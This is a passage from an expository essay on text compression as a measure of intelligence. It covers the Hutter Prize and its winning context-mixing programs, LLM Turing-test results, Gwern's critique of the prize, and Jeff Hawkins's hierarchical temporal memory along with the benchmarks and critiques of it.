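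Mahoney opposed using a larger text partly because the best compressors of the time would have run out of memory. He also argued that more text would lead to worse models. Suppose "star" often occurs near "moon", and "moon" near "night". A program with little text has to infer that "star" and "night" are related, while a program with a lot of text can count how often they occur together. Mahoney called this the tendency to "get lazy". He wanted models that could judge new sentences by rules of grammar and meaning, as people do.

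Part of this worry soon proved justified, when Google's engineers used trillions of words to store more phrases in their translation system. But with neural networks, more text led to much better models. Meta trained its 2024 language model LLaMa-3.1-405B on trillions of tokens, far more text than its weights could have stored word for word. A network trained on much more text than it can store still has to find regularities, so a small text isn't necessary to discourage memorisation.

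Turing's memory figure was also much too low for the machines people built. The LLaMa model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 6.5 trillion bits at two bytes per parameter, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. A gigabyte may still be enough in principle, because people learn to converse from about that much language, but they also learn by seeing, acting and talking to others, which no compressor of Wikipedia can do.

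### Machines that pass the Turing test

In experiments first reported in 2025, language models passed the Turing test, which Mahoney had used to define AI. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had 126 students and 158 paid online workers take turns as judges and as human contestants. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes and then chose which was human. A later experiment allowed 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention.

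The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A machine they couldn't tell from a person would score about 50%.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
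| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The persona was a set of written instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. All the language models, with or without the persona, received the rules of the game and news from after their training. The software delayed their messages to imitate a person typing.

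These systems' training also went beyond text prediction. After pretraining, their developers used reinforcement learning to shape how they respond, partly to make them answer as helpful assistants. Jones and Bergen note that without instructions a model would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. The persona probably had to counteract some of this reinforcement learning. Mahoney's ideal machine would need no persona, since it only imitates people. The experiments included no model trained only to predict text, so they can't show that prediction alone is enough. They do show that prediction that is far from perfect can be enough to pass as human in a short conversation, given further training and suitable instructions. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

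Mahoney's 1999 formula allows a machine to beat real people, as GPT-4.5 did. If the machine's answers had exactly the human distribution, judges would pick it half the time. To be picked more often, it has to fit the judges' expectations more closely than people do, which is the condition H_J(M) < H_J(L). Jones and Bergen reach the same explanation without the formula, and add that judges also compare answers with what they expect from an AI. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

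The judges also tested intelligence less than Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A contestant's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that it was human. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it can predict and write English far better. The same LLaMa model, with nearly the same instructions, won 45% of its games against students and 65% against online workers. This kind of dependence on the people involved made Mahoney prefer a compression score.

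## The Hutter Prize and the programs that won it

In August 2006 Hutter launched a contest much like the one Bowery had proposed. He offered shares of a €50,000 fund to anyone who could set a new record for compressing enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of enwik9. On the prize's main web page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, he says the aim is to encourage intelligent programs "as a path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The records are exact and public, and since 2021 the winners have had to publish their code, so anyone can check what kind of work made the files smaller and whether the programs also gained general ability.

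### The rules

If L is the previous record in bytes, S the size of the new entry and Z the fund, the winner receives

award = Z × (L − S) / L

The first winner, in September 2006, reduced the record by 6.8% and received the same share of the €50,000 fund, or €3,416. The fund doesn't shrink after an award. Programs had to run on an ordinary home computer of the time, within about 1 GB of memory, 10 GB of disk space and ten hours.

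In 2020 Hutter enlarged the contest tenfold. Contestants now compress enwik9 for a share of a €500,000 fund, and their programs may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space. The rules set the time limit at 70,000 hours divided by the computer's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test. That allows about 49 hours on one core of the laptop Hutter uses to check entries. Contestants can't use GPUs, the graphics chips on which most researchers train neural networks. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, so the smallest award is €5,000.

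An entry's size is the size of the compressor plus the size of a self-extracting archive, a program that recreates enwik9 when run with no input. Many contests count only the archive. In the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* questions and answers, Hutter says he includes the compressor because compressing is the part of the task that involves learning. Counting the compressor also stops contestants from doing the hard work by hand, or on a huge computer, before they submit.

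The programs don't have to work on any other file. Hutter expected this to matter little, because he thought major progress would come from programs that learn the rules of language from the text, and that such programs would also compress other texts well.

### Context mixing

The winning programs all belong to a family that uses context mixing. They contain many small models, each of which predicts the next bit of the file from a different part of what came before. One model might use the last three characters, another the previous two words, and another the cell above in a table. A match model looks for the last place where the recent text occurred and predicts whatever followed it there. The program combines these predictions as follows:

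1. Each model gives a probability p that the next bit is 1.
2. The mixer converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 for a probability of 1/2, positive for higher probabilities and negative for lower ones.
3. It multiplies each model's log-odds by that model's weight and adds up the results.
4. It converts the sum x back to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and an arithmetic coder uses this to encode the bit.
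5. Once the bit is known, the mixer calculates the error, which is the bit minus the predicted probability. It then changes each weight by a small learning rate times the error times that model's log-odds.

Suppose there are two models, both with a weight of 0.5, and they give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6:

| | Probability of a 1 | Log-odds | Log-odds × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 0.9 | 2.197 | 1.099 |
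| Second model | 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.203 |
| Mixer | 0.786 | 1.301 | |

The mixer outputs about 0.79, while a plain average would be 0.75. Working in log-odds gives a confident model more influence, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the probability but multiplies the odds by about ten. The weights also don't have to add up to 1. If two models use independent evidence and both predict 0.9, the mixer can learn to give each a weight of 1 and output 0.988, whereas any average of the two would be 0.9.

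If the next bit is a 1, encoding it takes 0.35 bits and the error is 0.214. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise to 0.547 and 0.509. If the bit is a 0, encoding it takes 2.22 bits and the weights fall to 0.327 and 0.468. The first model's weight falls more because its wrong prediction was more confident. The decompressor makes the same changes, so the file doesn't have to contain any weights.

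The mixer is a simple neural network with one layer of weights. It learns how much weight to give each model's prediction but cannot create new kinds of context, so programmers have to invent those.

### From neural networks to PAQ and cmix

In 1996, ten years before the prize, Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil trained a three-layer neural network to predict each character for an arithmetic coder, using the network alone for prediction. This method compressed English and German newspaper articles to 2.94 bits per character. Mahoney (2000), in *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*, reports that training on 10 to 20 kilobytes of text took days on a workstation and that, once trained, the network ran a thousand times slower than standard methods.

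Mahoney's own network did the same amount of work in about two seconds on an ordinary PC. It had four million inputs, each standing for a context such as a particular sequence of three characters, but only five were active at a time, so the program had to read and change only five weights per bit. It compressed *Alice in Wonderland* to 2.13 bits per character in 26 seconds. The best conventional compressor reached 2.06 bits in 134 seconds, and gzip reached 2.85 bits.

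Mahoney also compared a smaller network, with four active inputs, against other ways of combining the same contexts. Relying on the longest context that had occurred before gave about 3.8 bits per character, averaging the four probabilities gave 3.12, and the network gave 2.30. In this early design, each weight represented the log-odds of a 1 in its context.

Part of the gain came from giving recent text more influence. In one context in *Alice*, the next bit was 0 dozens of times in a row and later 1 dozens of times in a row, so a count over the whole book predicted the next bit poorly. Mahoney had turned to neural networks hoping they could learn grammar and meaning, but he noted at the end of the paper that he had not yet tried any model that did so.

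In 2001 Mahoney began PAQ, a series of free compressors whose code anyone could change. The first version replaced the neural network from his 2000 paper with a fixed weighted average of several models' predictions. The sixth, in 2003, adjusted the weights as it ran, and by early 2006 PAQ was again using a neural network to combine the predictions. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists the compressed size of enwik8, excluding the decompressor, as 25.4 million bytes for the 2000 network, 22.2 million for the first PAQ, 19.6 million for the sixth, and 18.3 million for paq8f, which became the baseline for the prize. Many volunteers contributed to PAQ, and the program that led the enwik9 ranking when the prize began was the 78th version in the series.

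Byron Knoll released cmix in 2014. It combined parts of several PAQ programs with many more models and needed about 30 GB of memory, far more than the prize allows. In 2016 Knoll added an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward from one symbol to the next. This made the compressed enwik9 about 1% smaller, but the program took about 50% longer to run.

### Eight awards

| Date | Winner | Program | Total bytes | Bits per character | Award |
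| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **enwik8** | | | | | |
| March 2006 | baseline (Matt Mahoney) | paq8f | 18,324,887 | 1.47 | |
| September 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 1.37 | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 1.32 | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 1.28 | €1,614 |
| November 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 1.22 | €2,085 |
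| **enwik9** | | | | | |
| July 2019 | baseline (Alexander Rhatushnyak) | phda9 1.8 | 116,673,681 | 0.93 | |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.92 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast-cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.91 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.90 | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.89 | €7,950 |

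The enwik8 record fell by 16.6% in eleven years and the enwik9 record by 5.0% in five. Hutter had predicted an improvement of at most 1% a year on enwik9, which was about right. Margaritov received more than the formula gives because nobody had beaten the baseline for almost a year, and Hutter had then relaxed the target by 5,000 bytes a day. The awards add up to €37,895, but the prize's main page lists a total of €29,945 because it omits the last award.

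Mahoney's benchmark and the Hutter Prize measure an entry's size differently. The benchmark lists fx2-cmix at 110,351,665 bytes, which counts the archive but not the compressor. The prize adds the compressor's 441,463 bytes.

One of the earliest improvements was a dictionary that replaces common words with short codes before the models process the text. In March 2006 Przemysław Skibiński added one to paq8f. It made the compressed enwik8 about 472,000 bytes smaller but the decompressor about 770,000 bytes bigger, a net loss under the prize's size rule, which counts both. The program that won the first award had a decompressor of only 174,616 bytes. The dictionary in fx2-cmix has 44,515 words and takes up about 100,000 bytes after compression.

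Reordering the articles helped much more in the enwik9 contest. A program that gives more weight to recent text predicts an article about a French village better if it has just processed one about another French village. Margaritov's starlit puts similar articles next to each other, and its decompressor restores the original order by sorting them alphabetically by title. When Knoll added this and other improvements from prize entries to cmix in 2021, its compressed version of enwik9 shrank by 3.6%.

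Orav and Knoll (2024) sorted the articles for *fx2-cmix*, the 2024 winner, with help from a commercial language model called voyage-large-2-instruct. The model turned each article into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content. Orav and Knoll reduced each list to a single number, sorted the articles by it, and then moved some types of page by hand. The entry includes the resulting order, which takes about 201,000 bytes, but not the language model, so it used some knowledge from a large neural network while adding little to its size.

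Other gains came from adapting the models to Wikipedia and to English. Orav's *fx-cmix* added contexts for brackets, quotations, tables, templates and links. Its successor uses a list of rules to strip the endings from words and recognise articles, conjunctions and several other types of word, so that some models can skip minor words and use the important ones. Orav and Knoll credit this with a large improvement. The entry was a small step towards the specialised theory of English that Burfoot had wanted, whereas Hutter had expected programs to learn such rules from the text.

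Speed mattered too, because a faster program can run more models within the time limit. The fx2-cmix program mixes 461 models and took 65 hours on a computer where the rules allowed 68. Kumar's winning program is mainly a faster version of starlit and cmix-hp, Knoll's 2021 entry, which won no award. By Mahoney's count, cmix-hp and Kumar's program both compress enwik9 to 113.7 million bytes, so Kumar's program did not predict text better than cmix-hp. Bowery (2023) announced the result in *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!* and defended it against the charge of being "mere" optimisation, arguing that better use of ordinary processors could influence how people design future hardware.

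Of two newer submissions, Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex extends fx2-cmix, and *cmix-obias* extends cmix-lex. The second runs 76% faster thanks to 15 optimisations, and uses the time saved for a larger LSTM. It also includes a tiny pretrained network with 23,002 bytes of weights. The prize's list of winners still ended with fx2-cmix in April 2026, and the description of cmix-obias mentions no award.

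### The "AI threshold"

The winning entry of May 2007 needed 1.319 bits per character, and a headline that year read "Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold". The threshold was 1.3, the upper end of Shannon's range for English. Rhatushnyak got below it in April 2009 with 1.279, and the 2024 winner needs 0.89 on the larger file. These programs are file compressors, not general AI, and nobody found that they could reason, plan or answer questions better than their predecessors.

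The threshold was badly chosen. Shannon's 1.3 bits per character was an upper bound on the entropy of one biography, and nobody had measured how well people predict Wikipedia's source files. A program that knows the format can easily predict much of the markup in those files. The articles also contain capitals, digits, foreign names and punctuation that Shannon's reader never had to guess, so a person might do better or worse on them than on the biography.

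The result also depends on the length of the file. Version 1.8 of phda9 compresses enwik8 to 1.20 bits per character and enwik9 to 0.93. It uses the same methods on both, but the longer file gives it ten times as much text to learn from, and some of the additional articles may be easier to predict. If 1.3 bits marked the human level, a program could reach it just by being given a longer file.

Even a fair human score would have been a weak threshold, as GPT-2 small showed when it later beat human predictors. The contest made this worse because contestants were trying to reduce one number on one known file. A 1% improvement on enwik9 is less than 0.009 bits per character. Contestants could save that much on tables and links, or by making the code faster, without helping the program understand any article. In the talk *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether the programs are learning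 grammar, meaning or only formatting, and says that PAQ8 probably did not overfit enwik9 but more recent entries probably do.

It is also hard to use what these programs have learned for anything besides compression. In 2024, a successor to cmix called gmix needed special changes before it could write text. Constant learning had helped context mixing since Mahoney's first network, but a program that keeps learning while it writes learns from its own output and soon repeats itself in a loop. gmix therefore turns learning off when it writes.

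Hutter acknowledges that compressors are now far below Shannon's upper estimate, and he uses the lower one, 0.6 bits per character. At that rate, enwik9 would take up 75 million bytes. He suggests people might be able to compress it that far, though this isn't a measured human score either. He expects most people would call a program AGI if it exceeded human performance at this task. If the record shrank by 1% a year, it would take about 39 more years to reach 75 million bytes.

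### Compression without the hardware limits

Mahoney's benchmark ranks programs on enwik9 and counts the decompressor, but it has no limits on hardware or time and offers no money. These were its leading entries on 25 March 2026, with gzip for comparison:

| Program | Method | Total bytes | Time to restore the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nncp v3.2 | transformer | 107,261,318 | 66 hours |
| cmix v21 | context mixing | 108,244,767 | 177 hours |
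| fx2-cmix | context mixing | 110,351,665 | 76 hours |
| jax-compress | LSTM | 113,393,442 | 31 hours |
| tensorflow-compress v4 | LSTM | 113,597,696 | 81 hours |
| gzip | repeated strings | 322,630,796 | 17 seconds |

The times come from different machines. The programs nncp, jax-compress and tensorflow-compress all use GPUs or similar chips.

The first version of Fabrice Bellard's nncp, in 2019, used an LSTM and compressed enwik9 to 125.8 million bytes. In 2021 Bellard switched to a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and the compressed size fell to 114.3 million bytes. Further tuning and a larger model reduced it to 107.3 million by 2023. The transformer in version 3 has about 199 million parameters, but nncp trains it while compressing, so the compressed file contains none of them. At two bytes each, they would take up almost 400 million bytes, nearly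 four times the size of that file.

By autumn 2026, nncp had lost the lead. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a program that took second place in September with 105,388,353 bytes. Like nncp, it trains a transformer during compression, but it starts from a smaller network trained beforehand. That network has 34 million parameters, which He compressed to 4.33 million bytes, or about one bit per parameter. The program copies the smaller network's two layers into the transformer's twelve before training continues on the file.

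Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 chips and about a week to compress or restore the file. By then a dozen compressors could beat its score, all of them hybrids rather than neural networks alone. With only a gigabyte to learn from, a transformer apparently still benefits from being combined with other kinds of model.

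### Gwern's criticism and Hutter's reasons

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, praises the size rule in the proposal *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) for neatly preventing cheating, but argues that it also makes the contest irrelevant to modern AI, which improves through huge models and huge collections of text. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text has to compress about 800 terabytes to make up for its extra size, but the prize uses only one gigabyte of text.

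Small pretrained models have the same problem. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports 0.94 bits per byte on enwik8 with a pretrained model of 135 million parameters, compared with 1.22 for the last enwik8 winner. But at two bytes per parameter, the model would be more than twice the size of the uncompressed file.

But the size rule by itself doesn't exclude large networks. Hutter points out that contestants can train the network during compression, as nncp does. The time limit and the ban on GPUs keep nncp out of the prize. Removing those limits would let transformers win, but the winner still wouldn't be anything like GPT-3, because the modern models that converse and write code learned from thousands of times more text than enwik9 contains.

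Hutter justifies the limits partly as a matter of fairness to people with little money. Early in the contest, one of the most successful entrants had no suitable computer and had to cycle seven or eight kilometres to use one with 512 megabytes of memory. Hutter also calculates that if half of 10,000 entrants each had to spend €100 on more memory, their total spending would equal the entire prize fund. He also wants to reward better ideas, and a contest without limits would reward whoever could afford the most computing. He excludes GPUs because they favour methods that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which puts other good ideas at a disadvantage.

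These are good reasons for a contest among hobbyists. But the limits help find methods for AI only if the methods that win on a small computer also do well on a large one. Hutter hoped they would, and wrote that he would be thrilled to see a winning algorithm excel at an AI task when given a thousand times the resources. So far the evidence is against this. Hand-built context models have won every award within the limits. On Mahoney's benchmark, which allowed more computing, a transformer overtook cmix in 2021, and transformers also proved to be the design that kept improving with far more data.

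Gwern also complains that after 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from giving researchers two convenient test files. The winners' methods largely support this. Compression developers mostly borrowed ideas from AI research rather than contributing to it. Knoll added an LSTM to cmix, Bellard adopted the transformer, and Orav and Knoll used a commercial model to sort articles. The prize did keep people interested in the connection between compression and intelligence, which He names as the inspiration for tufazip.

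Gwern proposes replacing the size rule with a test on text that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody could memorise the answers in advance. Contestants would submit a finished system of any size. The organisers would then run it on the changes people made to Wikipedia over the following month or year, with a fixed amount of computing per prediction. To do well, a system would have to predict which facts would go out of date and which articles would grow, as well as how people write.

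Each system would also see the current champion's predictions as it went along, and would score only for the bits it saved compared with the champion. If the champion needed a million bits to encode a month of changes and a new system needed 990,000, the new system would score 10,000. A system that copied the champion would score nothing, however large it was, so contestants would have to find mistakes the champion still makes. Gwern also suggests giving a bonus for correct predictions that no rival made, and combining several recent entries to form the champion.

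This would suit modern language models much better, but it would lose some of the qualities that first attracted people to compression tests. Anyone can repeat a run on enwik9 and compare the result with one from 2006. Under Gwern's plan the text would be different each time, so a score of 10,000 bits in a quiet month might not mean the same as 10,000 in a month full of unexpected news. The organisers would also have to run very large systems themselves. The plan limits the computing used for each prediction but not for training, so a person with one old computer would have little chance against a large company unless the champion's predictions made up most of the difference.

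## Jeff Hawkins's memory-prediction framework

Jeff Hawkins thought that machines would never be intelligent unless their designers cared whether they worked like brains, which entrants to the Hutter Prize did not have to do. He had wanted since 1979 to find out how brains work and then build machines on the same principles. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejected his application in 1981, when its AI researchers saw no need to study brains. He went into mobile computing instead, where he became known for developing the PalmPilot handheld computer, and founded an institute for brain theory in 2002. In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins and Blakeslee argue that the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, is a memory that constantly predicts its own input, and that this prediction is the foundation of intelligence.

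### A memory that predicts

Hawkins dates the idea to a day in April 1986. Looking around his office, he asked himself what would happen if a blue coffee cup appeared among the familiar objects. He would notice it at once, without going through a list of everything in the room, so his brain must already have expected the room to look a certain way. The book's other main example is a front door that someone has secretly altered. If the knob has moved an inch, or the door weighs less than before, the owner notices within seconds. A stored list of the door's properties, which a computer could check, would never be complete, and neurons are too slow to work through one. Hawkins and Blakeslee conclude that every region of the neocortex constantly predicts its next input, and that people usually notice only the predictions that fail.

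The predictions come from stored relationships. People recognise a tune in any key, so they must remember the intervals between notes rather than the notes themselves. If the last note was C and the next interval is a major third upwards, the listener expects E. Listeners also predict words. After "please pass me the", they expect "salt", "pepper" or "mustard" but not "sidewalk". A language model computes very similar predictions.

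Hawkins adopted the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's idea that all parts of the neocortex run the same basic algorithm. If that is right, guessing what a friend will say and expecting the feel of a doorknob are the same kind of process, and higher intelligence needs no separate explanation.

The book acknowledges that neuroscientists had already proposed parts of this. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of the visual cortex in which each higher area sends a prediction to the area below, and the lower area sends back only the errors. After training on photographs of natural scenes, some of the model's units responded much more to short lines than to long ones, as some real neurons do, because the ends of a long line make its middle predictable. Karl Friston later extended the idea to brain function in general. Under his free-energy principle, a brain reduces its surprise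 (the same quantity as code length) by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true.

The coffee cup and the door are good evidence that brains predict all the time, but much weaker evidence that prediction is all there is to intelligence. The book's own account of behaviour suggests that it isn't. A rat in a maze has a small neocortex attached to an older brain much like a reptile's. The neocortex records what the rat senses and does, so on the next visit the rat can recall that turning right led to cheese. But the older brain supplies the hunger and most of the movement. The older brain has the role that reward has in AIXI, so prediction explains only one component of what the rat does. Hawkins and Blakeslee still call behaviour a by-product of prediction, and they would measure a machine's intelligence by "the predictive ability of a hierarchical memory".

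### Hierarchical temporal memory

In 2005 Hawkins founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to turn the theory into software, called hierarchical temporal memory or HTM. The name covers two different algorithms. George's early version arranged nodes in a tree. Each node learned which patterns were common in its part of an image and grouped those that tended to follow one another as the image moved. It passed the probabilities of these groups up the tree, received predictions from the level above, and combined the two using Bayes' rule. George left in 2010, and around that time Numenta switched to a design modelled on single neurons, which uses patterns of active cells instead of explicit probabilities.

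This later version depends on sparse activity, meaning only a small share of the cells is active at any moment. Hawkins and Ahmad (2015), in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, give an example with 2,000 of 200,000 cells active. One branch of a neuron has connections, or synapses, to ten of those 2,000 cells, and it responds only if all ten fire together. The chance that a random pattern of 2,000 cells would include all ten is about 0.01 to the tenth power, or more exactly 9.8 × 10^(−21), so ten connections are enough to recognise the pattern.

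The neuron can tolerate noise if it has more connections than its threshold requires. With twenty connections and a threshold of ten, it recognises the pattern even when half of the twenty connected cells are silent. Hawkins and Ahmad put the chance of a false match at 1.6 × 10^(−18), but their formula gives about 1.6 × 10^(−15), which is still negligible. At twenty connections per pattern, a neuron with 6,000 connections could recognise about 300 patterns.

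Numenta's software used a smaller network of 2,048 columns with 32 cells each. All the cells in a column respond to the same input, and the context determines which of them fires. Suppose the network has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter C activates the same 40 columns in both, but different cells within those columns. The cells that fire when the sequence began with A lead to a prediction of D, and those that fire when it began with X lead to a prediction of Y. With one of 32 cells firing in each of 40 columns, there are 2^200 possible codes for C in different contexts.

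Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, give the rules for each step:

1. The new input activates the 40 columns that match it best.
2. If some cells in an active column had predicted the input, only those cells fire. If none had, all 32 fire, which signals a surprise.
3. Any cell with a branch that has more than 15 working connections to the cells now firing becomes "predictive". It doesn't fire yet, but it will fire ahead of its neighbours if its column is active at the next step.
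4. The connections change according to which predictions came true.

Step 2 also lets the network make several predictions at once. If it receives only "BC", with no first letter, all the cells for B fire, and the network then predicts both D and Y.

Learning adjusts a number between 0 and 1 for each connection, and a connection works only when its number is above 0.5. After a correct prediction, the connections that contributed to it gain 0.1 and the others on the same branch lose 0.1. After a wrong prediction, the connections that contributed to it lose 0.01. A new connection starts at 0.21, so it begins to work after three correct predictions. Because a correct prediction adds ten times as much as a wrong one subtracts, a prediction can persist if it comes true more than about once in eleven times.

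The network therefore learns which symbols may come next but not how probable each one is. When Numenta needed probabilities, it added a separate classifier that learned to calculate them from the active cells. Unlike the mixer in a PAQ compressor or a neural language model, the main network doesn't minimise code length or any other overall error. Cui and colleagues took the network's learning rule from studies of how real neurons form connections.

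### Numenta's sequence tests

Cui and colleagues compared HTM with several other methods, including an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that Knoll later added to cmix. The first task was to predict the last symbol of each short artificial sequence in a continuous stream, where a random symbol followed each sequence. The last symbol depended on how the sequence had begun. HTM reached 100% accuracy after seeing each symbol once. An LSTM also reached 100%, but only with repeated retraining on the latest 9,000 symbols. When the researchers swapped the sequences' endings, HTM recovered much faster, because the LSTM's retraining data still contained the old endings. HTM also lost no accuracy when they deleted up to 30% of its cells.

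The comparison was not very fair to the LSTM, which had only 20 internal units, while the HTM network had 65,536 cells. The LSTM also failed when each sequence had four possible endings, partly because of how the researchers encoded the symbols. They gave each symbol a list of 25 random numbers, and a network predicting four such lists at once tends to output their average, which may resemble none of them. Neural language models avoid this with a separate output for each possible next token. Cui and colleagues knew of this solution but thought it unsuitable for large or open-ended sets of symbols. Language models have since used it with vocabularies of 50,000 tokens and more.

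The second task was to predict the number of taxi passengers in New York two and a half hours ahead, using real counts for each half hour. HTM and the LSTM had similar errors, and both did much better than the other methods. The researchers then cut weekday morning traffic in the data by 20% and raised night traffic by the same percentage. HTM's error returned to normal in about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

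An independent retest did not support the claim that HTM could match an LSTM on the taxi data. Struye and Latré (2020), in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction*, tuned the rival networks more carefully and found that they could beat HTM by over 30% while running faster. HTM needed the time of day and the day of the week as inputs to recognise daily and weekly patterns, but the LSTM could find them in the passenger counts alone. The parts of HTM and the LSTM that handle sequences added nothing to their accuracy. Simple networks without such parts did as well or better, so taxi demand was a poor test of a theory about sequence memory.

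### The anomaly benchmark

Numenta's main commercial use for HTM was detecting unusual events in streams of data, such as a failing machine or an overloaded server. A system that predicts its input can detect anomalies by noticing when its predictions fail. The detector compares each new value with HTM's predictions and raises an alarm only when the errors are unusually large for that stream, so a stream that is always erratic doesn't trigger constant alarms.

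Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark to test such detectors. It contains 58 data files with about 365,000 measurements, and people labelled the anomalies by hand. Each anomaly has a window of time around it. A detector earns more points for an alarm early in the window, and loses points for false alarms and for anomalies it misses. A perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. Lavin and Ahmad scored each detector with three sets of weights:

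| Detector | Standard | Heavier penalty for false alarms | Heavier penalty for misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numenta's HTM | 64.7 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| Twitter's ADVec | 47.1 | 33.6 | 53.5 |
| Etsy's Skyline | 35.7 | 27.1 | 44.5 |
| Random alarms | 16.8 | 5.8 | 25.9 |

In one file, of temperatures inside a large industrial machine, only HTM detected a subtle change that preceded a catastrophic failure.

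HTM won clearly, but Numenta had designed the benchmark, and the data have serious flaws. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found that a single line of simple code could solve most of Numenta's examples. They also examined its New York taxi data, in which five anomalies are labelled, including Thanksgiving, a blizzard and the city's marathon. The labellers attributed one anomaly to the marathon, but it was caused by the clocks changing on the same day. At least seven other events deserved a label just as much, among them Independence Day, Labor Day and a large protest. A detector that found all of these but none of the official five would score very badly, even though its detections were correct.

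Wu and Keogh advised researchers to abandon this benchmark and three others, from Yahoo, NASA and a university laboratory. They knew of no convincing evidence that deep learning detected anomalies better than much simpler methods. They added that a detector tested on flawed data may still be useful, so HTM may well have been a good anomaly detector, but its benchmark scores can't establish that. Finding a spike in a server's workload is also a much simpler task than those Hawkins's theory was meant to explain.

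### Why HTM did not lead to general AI

HTM's difficulties were already visible in Numenta's own results. On the Reber grammar, a standard test in which a network learns the rules behind strings of letters, HTM was right 98.4% of the time and the LSTM 100%. Cui and colleagues explain that HTM learns a grammar approximately, by memorising example sentences. When they replaced one symbol inside each sequence with a random one, HTM's accuracy fell to about 50%, because it lost the information about how the sequence had begun.

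An even greater limitation was that HTM could not learn which inputs were alike. In the artificial tests, every symbol had a random code, so what the network learned about one symbol didn't carry over to similar ones. For numbers and dates, engineers wrote encoders by hand that gave similar values overlapping codes. Struye and Latré knew of no general encoder for sound. Bengio's small neural language model of 2000 had already learned from text which words are alike, and such learning became central to deep learning.

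Hawkins's commitment to biology made such problems harder to solve. In 2004 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reviewed his ideas in the online journal DynaPsych. Goertzel tended to agree that computers built on the brain's general principles could reach human-level intelligence, but asked how abstract those principles had to become before anyone could turn them into working software. Hawkins seemed to think they could stay close to the brain. Hawkins and Ahmad accordingly required every connection to learn only from activity in its own neuron, with no overall objective. This rules out backpropagation, which deep learning uses to adjust all of a network's layers together to reduce a single final error. Numenta's sequence tests used a single layer with no feedback from higher layers, so they did not test the hierarchy that gave HTM its name.

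The networks also stayed small. Hawkins and Blakeslee estimated that a human neocortex has 32 trillion synapses. Storing them would take about 8 trillion bytes, or eighty ordinary hard drives in 2004, which they considered within reach of a laboratory. Under Numenta's settings, the network in the sequence tests could have at most about 1.1 billion connections, about one 30,000th as many. It had also handled only simple streams of symbols or numbers, and its developers did not know whether it would work on speech or video. Meanwhile, researchers in self-supervised deep learning were training much larger networks on far richer data.

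Hawkins and his colleagues answered that the usual benchmarks leave out much of what brains do. Most benchmarks have separate training and test data with the same statistics, while a brain has to learn continuously in a changing world. Cui and colleagues also wanted to judge a system by whether it makes several predictions at once, keeps working despite damage and noise, and handles new problems without anyone adjusting its settings. The complaint is reasonable, and ordinary language models still don't learn continuously, since their weights don't change while people use them. But the complaint can't explain the results on the taxi data, because that was a continuous stream that Numenta itself had chosen.

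HTM has had some use in neuroscience, and it could be roughly right about the neocortex even if it is a poor way to build AI. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (2021) rebuilt it from more realistic neurons so that experimenters could check it against recordings from real brains. The rebuilt network learned to predict and replay complex sequences.

### The Thousand Brains Project

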